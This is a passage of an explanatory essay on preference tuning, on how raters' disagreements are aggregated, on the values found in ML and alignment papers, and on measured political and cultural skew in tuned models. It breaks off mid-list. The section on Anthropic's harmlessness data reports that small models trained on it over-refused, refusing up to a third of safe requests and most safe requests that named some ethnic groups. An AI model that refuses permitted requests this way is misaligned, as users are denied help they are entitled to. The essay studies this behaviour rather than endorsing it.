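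All of this describes an ideal optimum, which real training only approximates. A reward model also generalizes across thousands of requests, so it may never learn the exact split on any one of them. The arithmetic is still better evidence than the bridges, because an engineer can train the same model twice with different values of β and compare the answers, while nobody can rebuild the parkways with higher arches to see who would have come to the beach. There is also usually no separate rule, like the ban on buses, that has already decided the matter. A company is unlikely to have a written policy that a 60–40 split over family advice should become 98–2, and without such a policy, the training procedure determines the result.

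### When raters differ in ways nobody recorded

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared score. But a 60–40 split in favor of A could mean that every rater chooses A 60% of the time, or that six raters in ten always choose A and the other four always choose B. The comparisons look the same in both cases if nobody records who made them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' judgments but is missing from the data, such as a rater's income or religion, or whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They prove that when hidden context is present, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule for elections in which voters rank all the candidates. For pairwise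 comparisons, an answer's Borda count is in effect its average share of wins against all the other answers.

When raters compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores rank answers in the same order as their average win rates. This is because these scores make each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins, and an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins.

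A third answer shows why this matters. Let C be a polite refusal to give family advice. Suppose the 60% rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A, because they would rather the model said nothing than encourage a son to confront his father. The average win rates are then as follows:

- A beats B with 60% of raters and C with 60%, for an average of 60%.
- B beats A with 40% and C with 100%, for an average of 70%.
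- C beats A with 40% and B with none, for an average of 20%.

The fitted scores now put B first, about 0.3 above A. That gap implies that only 42% of raters prefer A to B, when in fact 60% do. With a low β, the model would then mostly give B. If the same raters had compared only A and B, the model would nearly always give A.

This result is not obviously unfair, because B is the answer that nobody ranks last and the Borda count tends to favor such compromises. But a developer should worry that the outcome depended on C, an answer that every rater thought worse than B. Whoever chooses which answers the raters compare therefore has some power over the result, and may not know it, much as a committee chair has power over decisions by setting the agenda.

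The Borda count also does not account for how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal aid for students from low-income families, so their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. The majority gains a little convenience, while some poorer students miss information they need to pay for college. The researchers propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can alert the developer to disagreement, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

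Researchers have measured political and cultural leanings in released models. Pooling of this kind is one way such leanings could arise, even if nobody at a company wanted them.

### Who has settled the matter

Whether a company wrongs the 40% depends partly on what it hired the raters to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and the same split means something different in each.

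Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. If the company favors plain speaking, the raters who chose patience made mistakes, and the company can overrule them. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project in preference tuning, in which the company settled disagreements itself. Its researchers openly wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Screening like this can exclude a minority before its members make any comparisons, and no value of β can restore their preferences.

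Under the evidence model, raters tell the designers something the designers don't already know. The meaning of a split between raters depends on the question. If they are judging a medication dosage, there is a right answer, and a majority of independent and fairly reliable people is more likely to find it than any one of them, so it makes sense for the tuned model to follow the majority nearly every time. But if the raters are there to show what a community finds offensive, the split is part of what the designers need to learn, and a tuned model that turns a 60–40 split into 98–2 misrepresents the community's views. Coyne therefore recommends keeping the percentages when the evidence is about a community's views. He places a 2022 Anthropic project under the evidence model because it mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

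On the authority model, raters have a right to decide because of whom they represent, whether or not their answer is correct. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He thinks they have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public, and probably only if the company also consents to be bound by their decisions. He argues that raters could in principle have authority over the company that employs them, since governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone. But he concedes that companies seldom give such consent explicitly.

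Even a legitimate legislature needs a voting rule, and Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point. He notes that it is easier to accept when there are many votes and the losers have other chances to win. Preference tuning may not offer them those chances. A single reward model can learn to score plain speaking higher on questions about parents, employers and neighbors alike, in which case people who prefer patience would lose on all of them.

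These roles conflict when developers combine them carelessly. A company cannot claim that its raters speak for the public if it removes those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that such claims can appear to shift responsibility for harmful answers away from the company while it keeps control, which he suggests calling responsibility laundering. His classification relies mainly on how researchers described their methods in published papers, so it is better evidence about those projects than about what companies do now.

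He also uses these distinctions to explain majoritarian collapse, in which a model ignores minority preferences it should consider. This can happen when the purpose is to represent the public but the developer uses practices suited to extension, such as dropping unusual raters or averaging out their judgments as noise. If he is right, a better formula alone would not be enough, because part of the damage occurs earlier, when the company selects and instructs the raters.

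### Choosing a rule openly

A developer can fairly reply that some rule is unavoidable, because a model has to give the man with the unpaid loan some answer. Leaving the starting model unchanged favors the people who wrote its training texts, reproducing the raters' split makes each user's answer partly a matter of chance, and following the majority disappoints the minority. No voting rule is perfect either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a few modest conditions together. One of these conditions, which the Borda count violates, is that the choice between A and B should not depend on C. Coyne makes a similar point about his own proposal, since any method that ends in a single reward already weighs some values against others.

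This reply defeats the complaint that preference tuning takes sides, since every alternative does too, but it leaves open which rule the company uses and who chose it. Developers can do more than adjust β. Jury learning (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) models each rater separately and lets the developer specify which groups should determine the result and in what proportions. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) prioritize the groups the model serves worst.

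Coyne prefers a separate procedure for each kind of question. He would let the company decide its assistant's tone, consult experts or well-informed raters on facts, sample a community about what it finds offensive, and give a representative group authority over whether the model takes a stand on political controversies. Separate procedures cost more to run, and someone must still rank their results when they conflict. Coyne would again ask whose judgment should settle that ranking, which is consistent but leaves open when to stop repeating the question.

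To choose openly, a developer would publish enough for an outsider to reconstruct the decision: who the raters were, what instructions they received, which answers they compared, whether the developer kept the percentage of raters who preferred each answer, and how the training parameter β affected those percentages. Publishing some contested requests would also help, if each showed how the raters split and how often the model gives each answer. Few users would read this, but researchers and advocates for a losing group could. Developers who train on written principles can go further and let a group from outside the company choose the principles, as in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI.

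Winner thought people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, because investment and habit soon fix what was flexible. That freedom may last longer with models, since developers can retune a model far more cheaply than a city can replace its bridges. Winner also observed that the people affected by such decisions differ in power and awareness. Publishing the rule would help the losing 40% see how they lost, but they would still need some way to make the company change the rule.

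## Values in machine learning research and in alignment papers

Developers who decide how preference tuning treats a minority take much of their method from published research. The researchers who devised the method had their own ideas of a good result, and developers may adopt those ideas along with it. Two teams have tried to identify these ideas by reading large samples of papers and counting the values in them. Their counts describe how researchers write. There is much less evidence that these habits shape models, and the most direct evidence concerns a single formula, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless.

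### What machine learning researchers praise

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, the most prestigious long-running machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They define a value as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and marked every property presented as good. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added other values as they found them.

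The readers ended up with 59 values. Birhane had counted 67 in her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), but the total depends partly on which near-synonyms the readers merge. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the readers were looking for ethical values of this kind.

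The team also graded how researchers justified their projects. Researchers mentioned no social need in 68% of the papers, and in another 17% they named one without explaining how their project was connected to it. They explained the connection in the remaining 15%, but only 4% of all the papers did so rigorously. One paper discussed possible negative effects, one mentioned them in passing, and 98 did neither, including papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces.

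The field also moved closer to industry. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19, and the share with an author from a big technology firm such as Google or Microsoft rose from 13% to 47%. If funding counts as well as authorship, 79% of the later papers had a corporate tie, up from 45%. Birhane and colleagues call this "consistent with" the values they found, and they cite others who argue that companies influence research. Their own data can't show whether companies shaped those values. That would require at least knowing whether the leading values changed as corporate involvement grew, and they leave comparisons between years to future work.

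The numbers on justification and harm are fairly reliable. Two people independently read 40% of the papers, and their agreement on these two questions was substantial. Their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate, though they agreed well on how common the values were relative to one another.

The team's interpretation, that researchers define these values in ways that concentrate power, is more open to dispute. Average accuracy gives every test case equal weight, so a system can score well while failing people who are rare in the data. Large datasets favor whoever can afford to collect and process them. Efficiency usually means the ability to train something bigger, and only 15% of the papers that praised it valued needing few resources. These are good observations about wording, but a method's effects can differ from its inventors' reasons for praising it. A cheaper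 training method also helps a university laboratory that couldn't afford the old one, even if the paper that introduced it mentions only scale.

Researchers who don't mention harm in a paper may still care about it. Conference papers are short, and researchers write them to persuade reviewers, which is partly why Birhane and colleagues chose them. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, who believe that a small group of industrialists constrains what researchers can say in mainstream computer science. If so, the papers are better evidence of what researchers could publish than of what they cared about. The sample also ends in 2019, before preference tuning became a standard way to build assistants, and NeurIPS has since asked researchers for statements on broader impact.

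A much larger study partly supports the findings of Birhane and colleagues. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Researchers in fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, while those in human-computer interaction and computer ethics wrote more about openness and less about efficiency and novelty. The priorities that Birhane and colleagues found are therefore not common to all of computing. But abstracts leave little room for discussing harm, and Birhane and colleagues found that automatic methods favor values that are easy to spot.

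### What alignment researchers mean by values

Human values are the declared subject of alignment papers, so one would expect these papers to differ from other machine learning research. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 of them in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four heavily cited works: a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, and two Anthropic papers on helpful and harmless assistants. They searched for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these works, sorted the 576 results by citations, and kept those that treated values as a central concern. Two of the co-authors then read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

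| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximization | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Names no group whose values are meant | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Treats values as fixed over time | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

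Utility maximization means choosing whatever has the highest expected score on a single scale. Smart and colleagues trace both this idea and the reliance on preferences to an economic theory that people's choices reveal what they value. In the case of the unpaid loan, a rater who picks the patient answer might believe that sons owe their fathers deference, or might just dislike the tone of the blunt one, but the comparison records only the choice. Smart and colleagues prefer "thick" descriptions, which explain a value within the life of the people who hold it, and they found these in only 3% of the papers. They recommend anthropology as a source, but they don't yet show how a developer would train a model on such descriptions.

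The kappa values in the last column of the table are a reason to treat the other columns with caution. Kappa measures how often two readers agree, corrected for chance. It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. Two readers who each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of the papers would agree on about 67% of the papers (0.79² + 0.21²). The actual readers agreed on 75%, which is only slightly better. Smart and colleagues report an average agreement of about 85%, but the 15 rows of their table average 70%. They resolved some disagreements through discussion and left others, which may explain part of the gap.

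Most of these papers probably don't define values, even allowing for the readers' disagreements, although the exact share is uncertain. If the 79% pools the individual readers' answers, and they disagreed on a quarter of the papers, then both readers found no definition in roughly two thirds. The figure for fixed values deserves almost no weight, since the readers agreed on that question for barely half the papers.

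Some of the other percentages partly reflect how the team built the sample. Papers that cite famous work on learning from preferences will mostly be about the same subject, and a reward model is a single scale by design. Smart and colleagues say that the 87% is unsurprising for this reason. It shows how common a technique is, and an engineer can use the technique without believing that all human values fit on one scale. The categories are also hard to apply. The 9% of papers that base values on principles include Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on hidden context, presumably because it draws on voting theory, but it is about how to combine preferences.

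The figures on raters are inconsistent. Smart and colleagues report that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, but also that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If the 29 are the remaining 23%, then about 126 papers used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. Agreement between coders on this question was also very low (kappa = 0.06). Both figures suggest that researchers often omit the number of raters, but neither is reliable enough to quote as a measurement.

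Failing to define "value-aligned" can matter outside research. Smart and colleagues, citing earlier work by one of the team, report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI was value-aligned. They say that nobody had independently evaluated the claim. Evaluating it would be hard without first agreeing on what "value-aligned" means.

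### The spread of "helpful, honest and harmless"

Smart and colleagues noticed that many researchers adopt values that Anthropic has already defined. Some of the papers they name use Anthropic's data, and others adopt helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as guiding principles. Their search began with two of the papers that popularized this formula, so they were bound to find it often. Still, the formula's history is a good test of whether researchers' values reach models, because the steps in its spread are documented. Philosophers have also criticized the formula itself.

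In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic defined an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The following year Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the same company built a dataset based on this idea, with one part for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and none specifically for honesty. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between pairs of its answers. For the helpfulness part, they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer, taking factual accuracy into account. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one.

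Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Bai's team had deliberately left harm undefined to encourage more varied conversations. Some workers took it to mean racist abuse or violent crime, while one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. The auditors read about 4,200 of the answers that workers had preferred as less harmful. They judged 11.8% acceptable because the model declined or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. The auditors labeled each conversation only once, so a second reader might shift these shares, but acceptable answers would have to be several times more common to make up most of the data.

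The dataset spread quickly, and by 2024 other researchers had cited it over 1,000 times and trained more than 200 models on it. Chehbouni and colleagues examined 100 prominent papers that cited it and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most researchers cited it as background or used it as a benchmark, a standard test for showing that a new training method beat an old one. This fits Birhane and colleagues' observation that researchers in the wider field prize measurable gains and reuse the same datasets for years without criticizing them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses the dataset and calls it "a standard benchmark for alignment research".

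Bai's team described a possible conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as a limitation of their data. Half of the 100 papers also mention the conflict, but usually without that caveat, as something safety requires. Some conflict is real, because a model cannot both explain how to kill someone and refuse to. But poor data can also make a model refuse innocent requests, and a researcher who expects a trade-off has less reason to check whether the data is the cause.

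The formula also reached models that judge other models. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) trained a reward model on the harmlessness comparisons, which turned the crowdworkers' unexplained idea of harm into an automatic score. Smart and colleagues also found that researchers increasingly use general language models instead of people to compare two answers. At least three papers appear both among their examples of this practice and among their examples of the formula's influence. This overlap suggests that these models may have graded answers by the formula, but doesn't prove it.

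Chehbouni and colleagues tested what the data does to a model. They chose three small models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because these had not had extensive safety training. They tuned one version of each on only the helpful part of the data and another on all of it, using direct preference optimization with β at 0.1, the setting at which a 60–40 split becomes 98–2. Here the technique's efficiency helped a university team check a company's work.

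Adding the harmless part raised the refusal rate for dangerous requests from under 2% to between 44% and 63%, depending on the model. It also raised the refusal rate for safe requests, from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. The GPT-2 version refused 92% of safe requests that contained the term "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", against 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The likely reason for this gap is that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, where workers were trying to provoke the model, while "young" and "old" appeared more often in the helpful part.

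To test that explanation, the team removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and trained the models again. Refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia. The explanation therefore probably accounts for some of these refusals, but it can't account for all of them. The models trained on the filtered data also refused fewer dangerous requests, so some of the improvement may come from refusing less in general.

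The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The GPT-2 version used the word "sorry" in 20% of its answers, sometimes in apologies for not understanding the question. The refusal score may therefore partly reflect learned incompetence rather than caution, as one would expect when failed answers make up 44.5% of the examples of good behavior.

### What carries over into models

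The experiment supports one step in the argument, that a dataset can shape a model's behavior. In Kroes and van de Poel's terms, harmlessness was the intended value, and a reluctance to answer questions about African Americans was among the realized ones. Nobody at Anthropic asked for this, just as nobody designed the tomato harvester to ruin small growers. But the models were small and date from 2019 to 2023, and the experiment cannot show how often current assistants do the same. Developers of current assistants also use other data and can test for the problem before release.

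The earlier links depend more on inference. Chehbouni and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and Meta built helpfulness and harmlessness into the training of Gemini and Llama 2. This shows that the objectives spread between companies, but each company could have written its own definitions and collected its own ratings. There is also no experiment on the effects of the values that Birhane and colleagues counted. Nobody has compared two otherwise identical models, one trained by researchers who prize performance and the other by researchers who prize justice, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

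Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models' choices fit utility theory more closely as the models become more capable. Smart and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers train models to maximize a score. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and a more capable model may simply contradict itself less often. Testing the same model before and after preference tuning would help to distinguish these explanations.

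### The culture of AI safety, and its defenders

When many researchers make the same choices, one reason may be that they trained in the same places. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that grew up around effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now) and the study of threats to human survival. They examine the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the same forums after work. Money also mattered, and in 2022 the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of the community's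 projects through his company's foundation, until the company went bankrupt.

Smart and colleagues quote the conclusion that this community's proposals have "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and ignore work outside its own disciplines. Shazeda Ahmed co-wrote both papers, and Birhane worked on both the survey of alignment papers and the earlier survey, so the three studies do not independently confirm one another. The cultural explanation is also incomplete. Cooking is one of the main topics in the helpful part of Anthropic's data, and worry about human extinction does not obviously explain hiring crowdworkers to rate answers about it. The wish to sell a pleasant assistant explains that hiring at least as well.

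The scope of the label "AI safety" is also unclear. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this view conflicts with how researchers and organizations in the field talk. On the simple view, the audit of Anthropic's dataset is itself AI safety research, and the field looks less closed than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. Isolation may also have had benefits. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who worried about extinction escaped academia's problems by building their own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

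Alignment researchers had given reasons for not defining values before Smart and colleagues criticized them for it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2023 that there was "No need to solve human values" before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. That position is reasonable for that goal, because people who disagree about family loyalty can still agree that they don't want a disaster. It is much less useful for an assistant that millions of people already ask about their families, since the model has to give some answer.

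Jan Leike and colleagues argued in 2018 that their approach, which also learns a reward from feedback, was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people could supply enough feedback. This claim applies the neutrality thesis to an alignment method. The arithmetic of preference tuning counts against it, because the same feedback can produce quite different models.

Others in the field share the critics' complaint. In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues objected that current methods rely on values that a small set of AI researchers selected, and they worked on adapting models to individual users instead. Smart and colleagues reply that this kind of pluralism keeps the economic view of values, because it still reduces each person's values to preferences.

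The InstructGPT paper takes the most straightforward approach, stating openly that the model was aligned to the preferences of its researchers and labelers and making no claim about human values more broadly. This disclosure does not make that group more representative, but outsiders can check the claim by asking similar people the same questions they put to the model.

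## Political and cultural skew measured in tuned models

Researchers can check a tuned model for political and cultural skew by using opinion polls. Pollsters have already asked representative samples of people thousands of questions, so researchers can ask the model the same ones and see whose answers it comes closest to. Many such tests have found that tuned models lean in some direction. These results don't show that tuning caused the lean, since the model may have had it already, or that anyone at the company wanted it.

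### Scoring a model against an opinion poll

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, covering subjects from abortion to automation. For each question, they took the model's probability for each answer letter as the next word, set refusals aside, and treated the result as the model's distribution of opinion. They compared this with the distribution among the Americans Pew had polled.

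Answers to poll questions usually have an order, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If the whole country answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the public than one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each bit of probability by the number of steps it has to move. The score for a single question is

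score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the distance and N is the number of answers apart from refusal. The greatest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over all the questions, it gives the model's representativeness.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and people and the model answer as follows:

| Answer | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
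|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Each gap is the probability that has to move from that answer to the next one down. The gaps add up to 1.1, so the score is 1 − 1.1/3, or about 0.63.

The formula also lowers a model's score for consistently giving the same answer. On this question, a model that picked among the four answers at random would score 0.97, because people are split almost evenly. A model that always chose the second answer would score only 0.70, although that answer is moderate and common. A low score can therefore mean that a model leans away from the public, or that it gives one answer where the public gives several.

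### Early comparisons of base and tuned models

Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models were further from the overall opinions of the American public than any of 60 demographic groups was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. OpenAI's preference-tuned text-davinci-003 matched the public less closely than davinci, which was only pretrained.

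Some of that drop is unrelated to political leaning. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, much as preference tuning with a low β turns a modest majority of raters into near certainty. Ada, the smallest of OpenAI's base models, came closest of all nine models to every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. This may be because its answers were closer to random, since it is unlikely to have understood every group best.

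Comparing groups within one model gives better evidence of a lean, because a model's certainty lowers its score with all of them. These are some of the scores:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

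Davinci was about equally close to liberals and to the very conservative, while text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals by 0.06, though it was closer to conservatives on religion. The order of the income groups also reversed between the two models. These gaps are small, but they are averages over many questions that have little to do with party. A bigger problem is that OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so the two differ in more than tuning. AI21's tuned model kept roughly the pattern of the base models, which suggests that the shift depends on how a company tunes its model.

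In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested 18 models in a simulated US presidential election and found that the models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The preference was stronger in tuned models than in their base versions.

Others extended the method beyond the United States. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that a tuned model's default answers to international survey questions were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to answer as someone from another country moved its answers toward that country's, though they sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the question did not reliably have the same effect. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues found that five OpenAI models gave answers reflecting cultural values similar to those of English-speaking and Protestant European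 countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the newer models' answers closer to those of its people in 71% to 81% of cases.

Michael Ryan and colleagues tested the effect of tuning more directly, also in 2024. They found that tuning created differences in how well models handled dialects of English and how closely they matched opinion in different countries, though it also improved the models in several other languages. The average improved, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these differences.

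### Whether questionnaires measure anything stable

Paul Röttger and colleagues argued in 2024 that the results of such tests may reflect the questionnaire more than the model. They studied the Political Compass, an online quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with a list of propositions. Researchers who give it to models usually add an instruction that forces the model to pick an answer. Without that instruction, the models answered differently. Rewording the instruction, paraphrasing the propositions, or letting the models answer freely also changed their answers. Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it isn't obvious which of these answers should count as the model's own.

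This makes some of the most striking results less useful. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports that every model in its test fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, but the models may have agreed partly because they all faced the same forced choice. Brookings, a Washington research institute, also used political quizzes when it tested seven chatbots. Its more useful finding is that the chatbots, apart from Elon Musk's Grok, had not moved much as politics in Washington shifted. Change over time is less sensitive to the faults of a particular quiz.

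Repeating questions in different wordings answers part of the objection. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement, including paraphrases and negations, and sampled 30 answers to each version. With 2,160 answers per statement, the wording of any one version matters very little. The models still tended to favor a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society. But they had to agree or disagree with each statement, so this method can't show what they would write if someone asked for advice.

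A model's tendency to agree with users can also skew the results, even when the questions are paraphrased thousands of ways. If the model infers that a political questionnaire comes from a progressive academic, its answers will partly reflect that inference.

### Slant in ordinary answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people judge what models write instead of relying on a questionnaire. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to Americans, who compared them head to head without knowing which model had written them. The study collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

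On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models. Republicans saw one in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. This agreement makes the result harder to attribute to Republicans' own politics. Users rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, and those from Musk's company xAI second. They could not reliably tell the average answer from Google or the Chinese company DeepSeek apart from a neutral one.

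One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, answered that abolition promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder, and users saw the answer as left-leaning. The example suggests that slant in ordinary answers often comes from what a model leaves out, which a quiz asking whether it agrees with a list of statements cannot detect.

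Perceived slant is an imperfect measure because people can see an accurate answer as biased or a wrong one as balanced. Hall acknowledges this and says that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceived slant. The three researchers planned further tests with questions on which the facts are clear.

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports similar results from more recent *Washington Post* tests of the models behind the main chatbots. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both sides (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

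The *Post* limited each answer to 30 words, which is barely enough for one argument. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence about the long answers people usually get. They are more useful for showing which argument a model gives when it has room for only one, and for ranking models under the same limit.

These studies suggest that the left lean on American political questions persists when models answer in their own words. It is much less uniform than the quiz results suggested, and some companies' models show little of it. The findings about cultural values and about models collapsing onto a single opinion have weaker support from such answers, because they come mainly from fixed questions.

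### Models from outside the United States

In February and March 2026, researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) tested American models, Alibaba's Qwen, and models from the French company Mistral, giving them no information about who was asking. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. Danish and American voters choose between different parties, so an answer that American users find neutral could still favor one side in Denmark.

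A model's country of origin seems to matter less than one might expect for its broader values. Zhang and colleagues compared models, including Chinese ones, with countries in the World Values Survey. Most of the models were farther from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the gap, on their squared measure of distance, came from a difference in average values. Of the 21 models they describe in detail, 11 also varied less in their answers than the most uniform country.

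Part of this distance may come from the method. People filled in a survey, whereas the models responded to scenarios the researchers had designed, and different questions can shift an average even when values are the same. Repeated answers from one model should also vary less than answers from thousands of people. Because the comparison uses finished models, it can't separate the effects of tuning from those of the training texts.

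A model's origin may matter more when the question is about countries themselves. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, with their base versions. They wrote 79 short scenarios about a clash between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. They asked each model which country had acted more justifiably, and then which had acted less justifiably. They repeated the questions with the order of the countries reversed. For their main results, they kept the 31 scenarios on which models usually answered the two questions consistently.

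The base version of Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China, but the tuned version favored China by average odds of about 18 to 1. It favored China much more strongly over the United States and Japan than over Indonesia or Venezuela. After tuning, all three Western models became less favorable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favorable.

Six out of seven is suggestive, but a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in eight if each model were equally likely to move either way. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. Two finished close to neutral, and Yi moved slightly against China. The test also forced the models to choose, which may not reveal all of a base model's preferences.

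The language of the prompt also made a difference. Mistral's tuned model disfavored France in English and favored it in French, but the English result may be unreliable because the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers. Qwen's preference for China fell from odds of about 18 to 1 to about 7 to 1 when the researchers asked in Chinese, which is evidence against the idea that a company's home language simply brings out loyalty to its home country.

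### How developers grade their own models

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company set out its own test. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each that run from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged conservative version declares that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't on the border. The neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades the answers for five faults:

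- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

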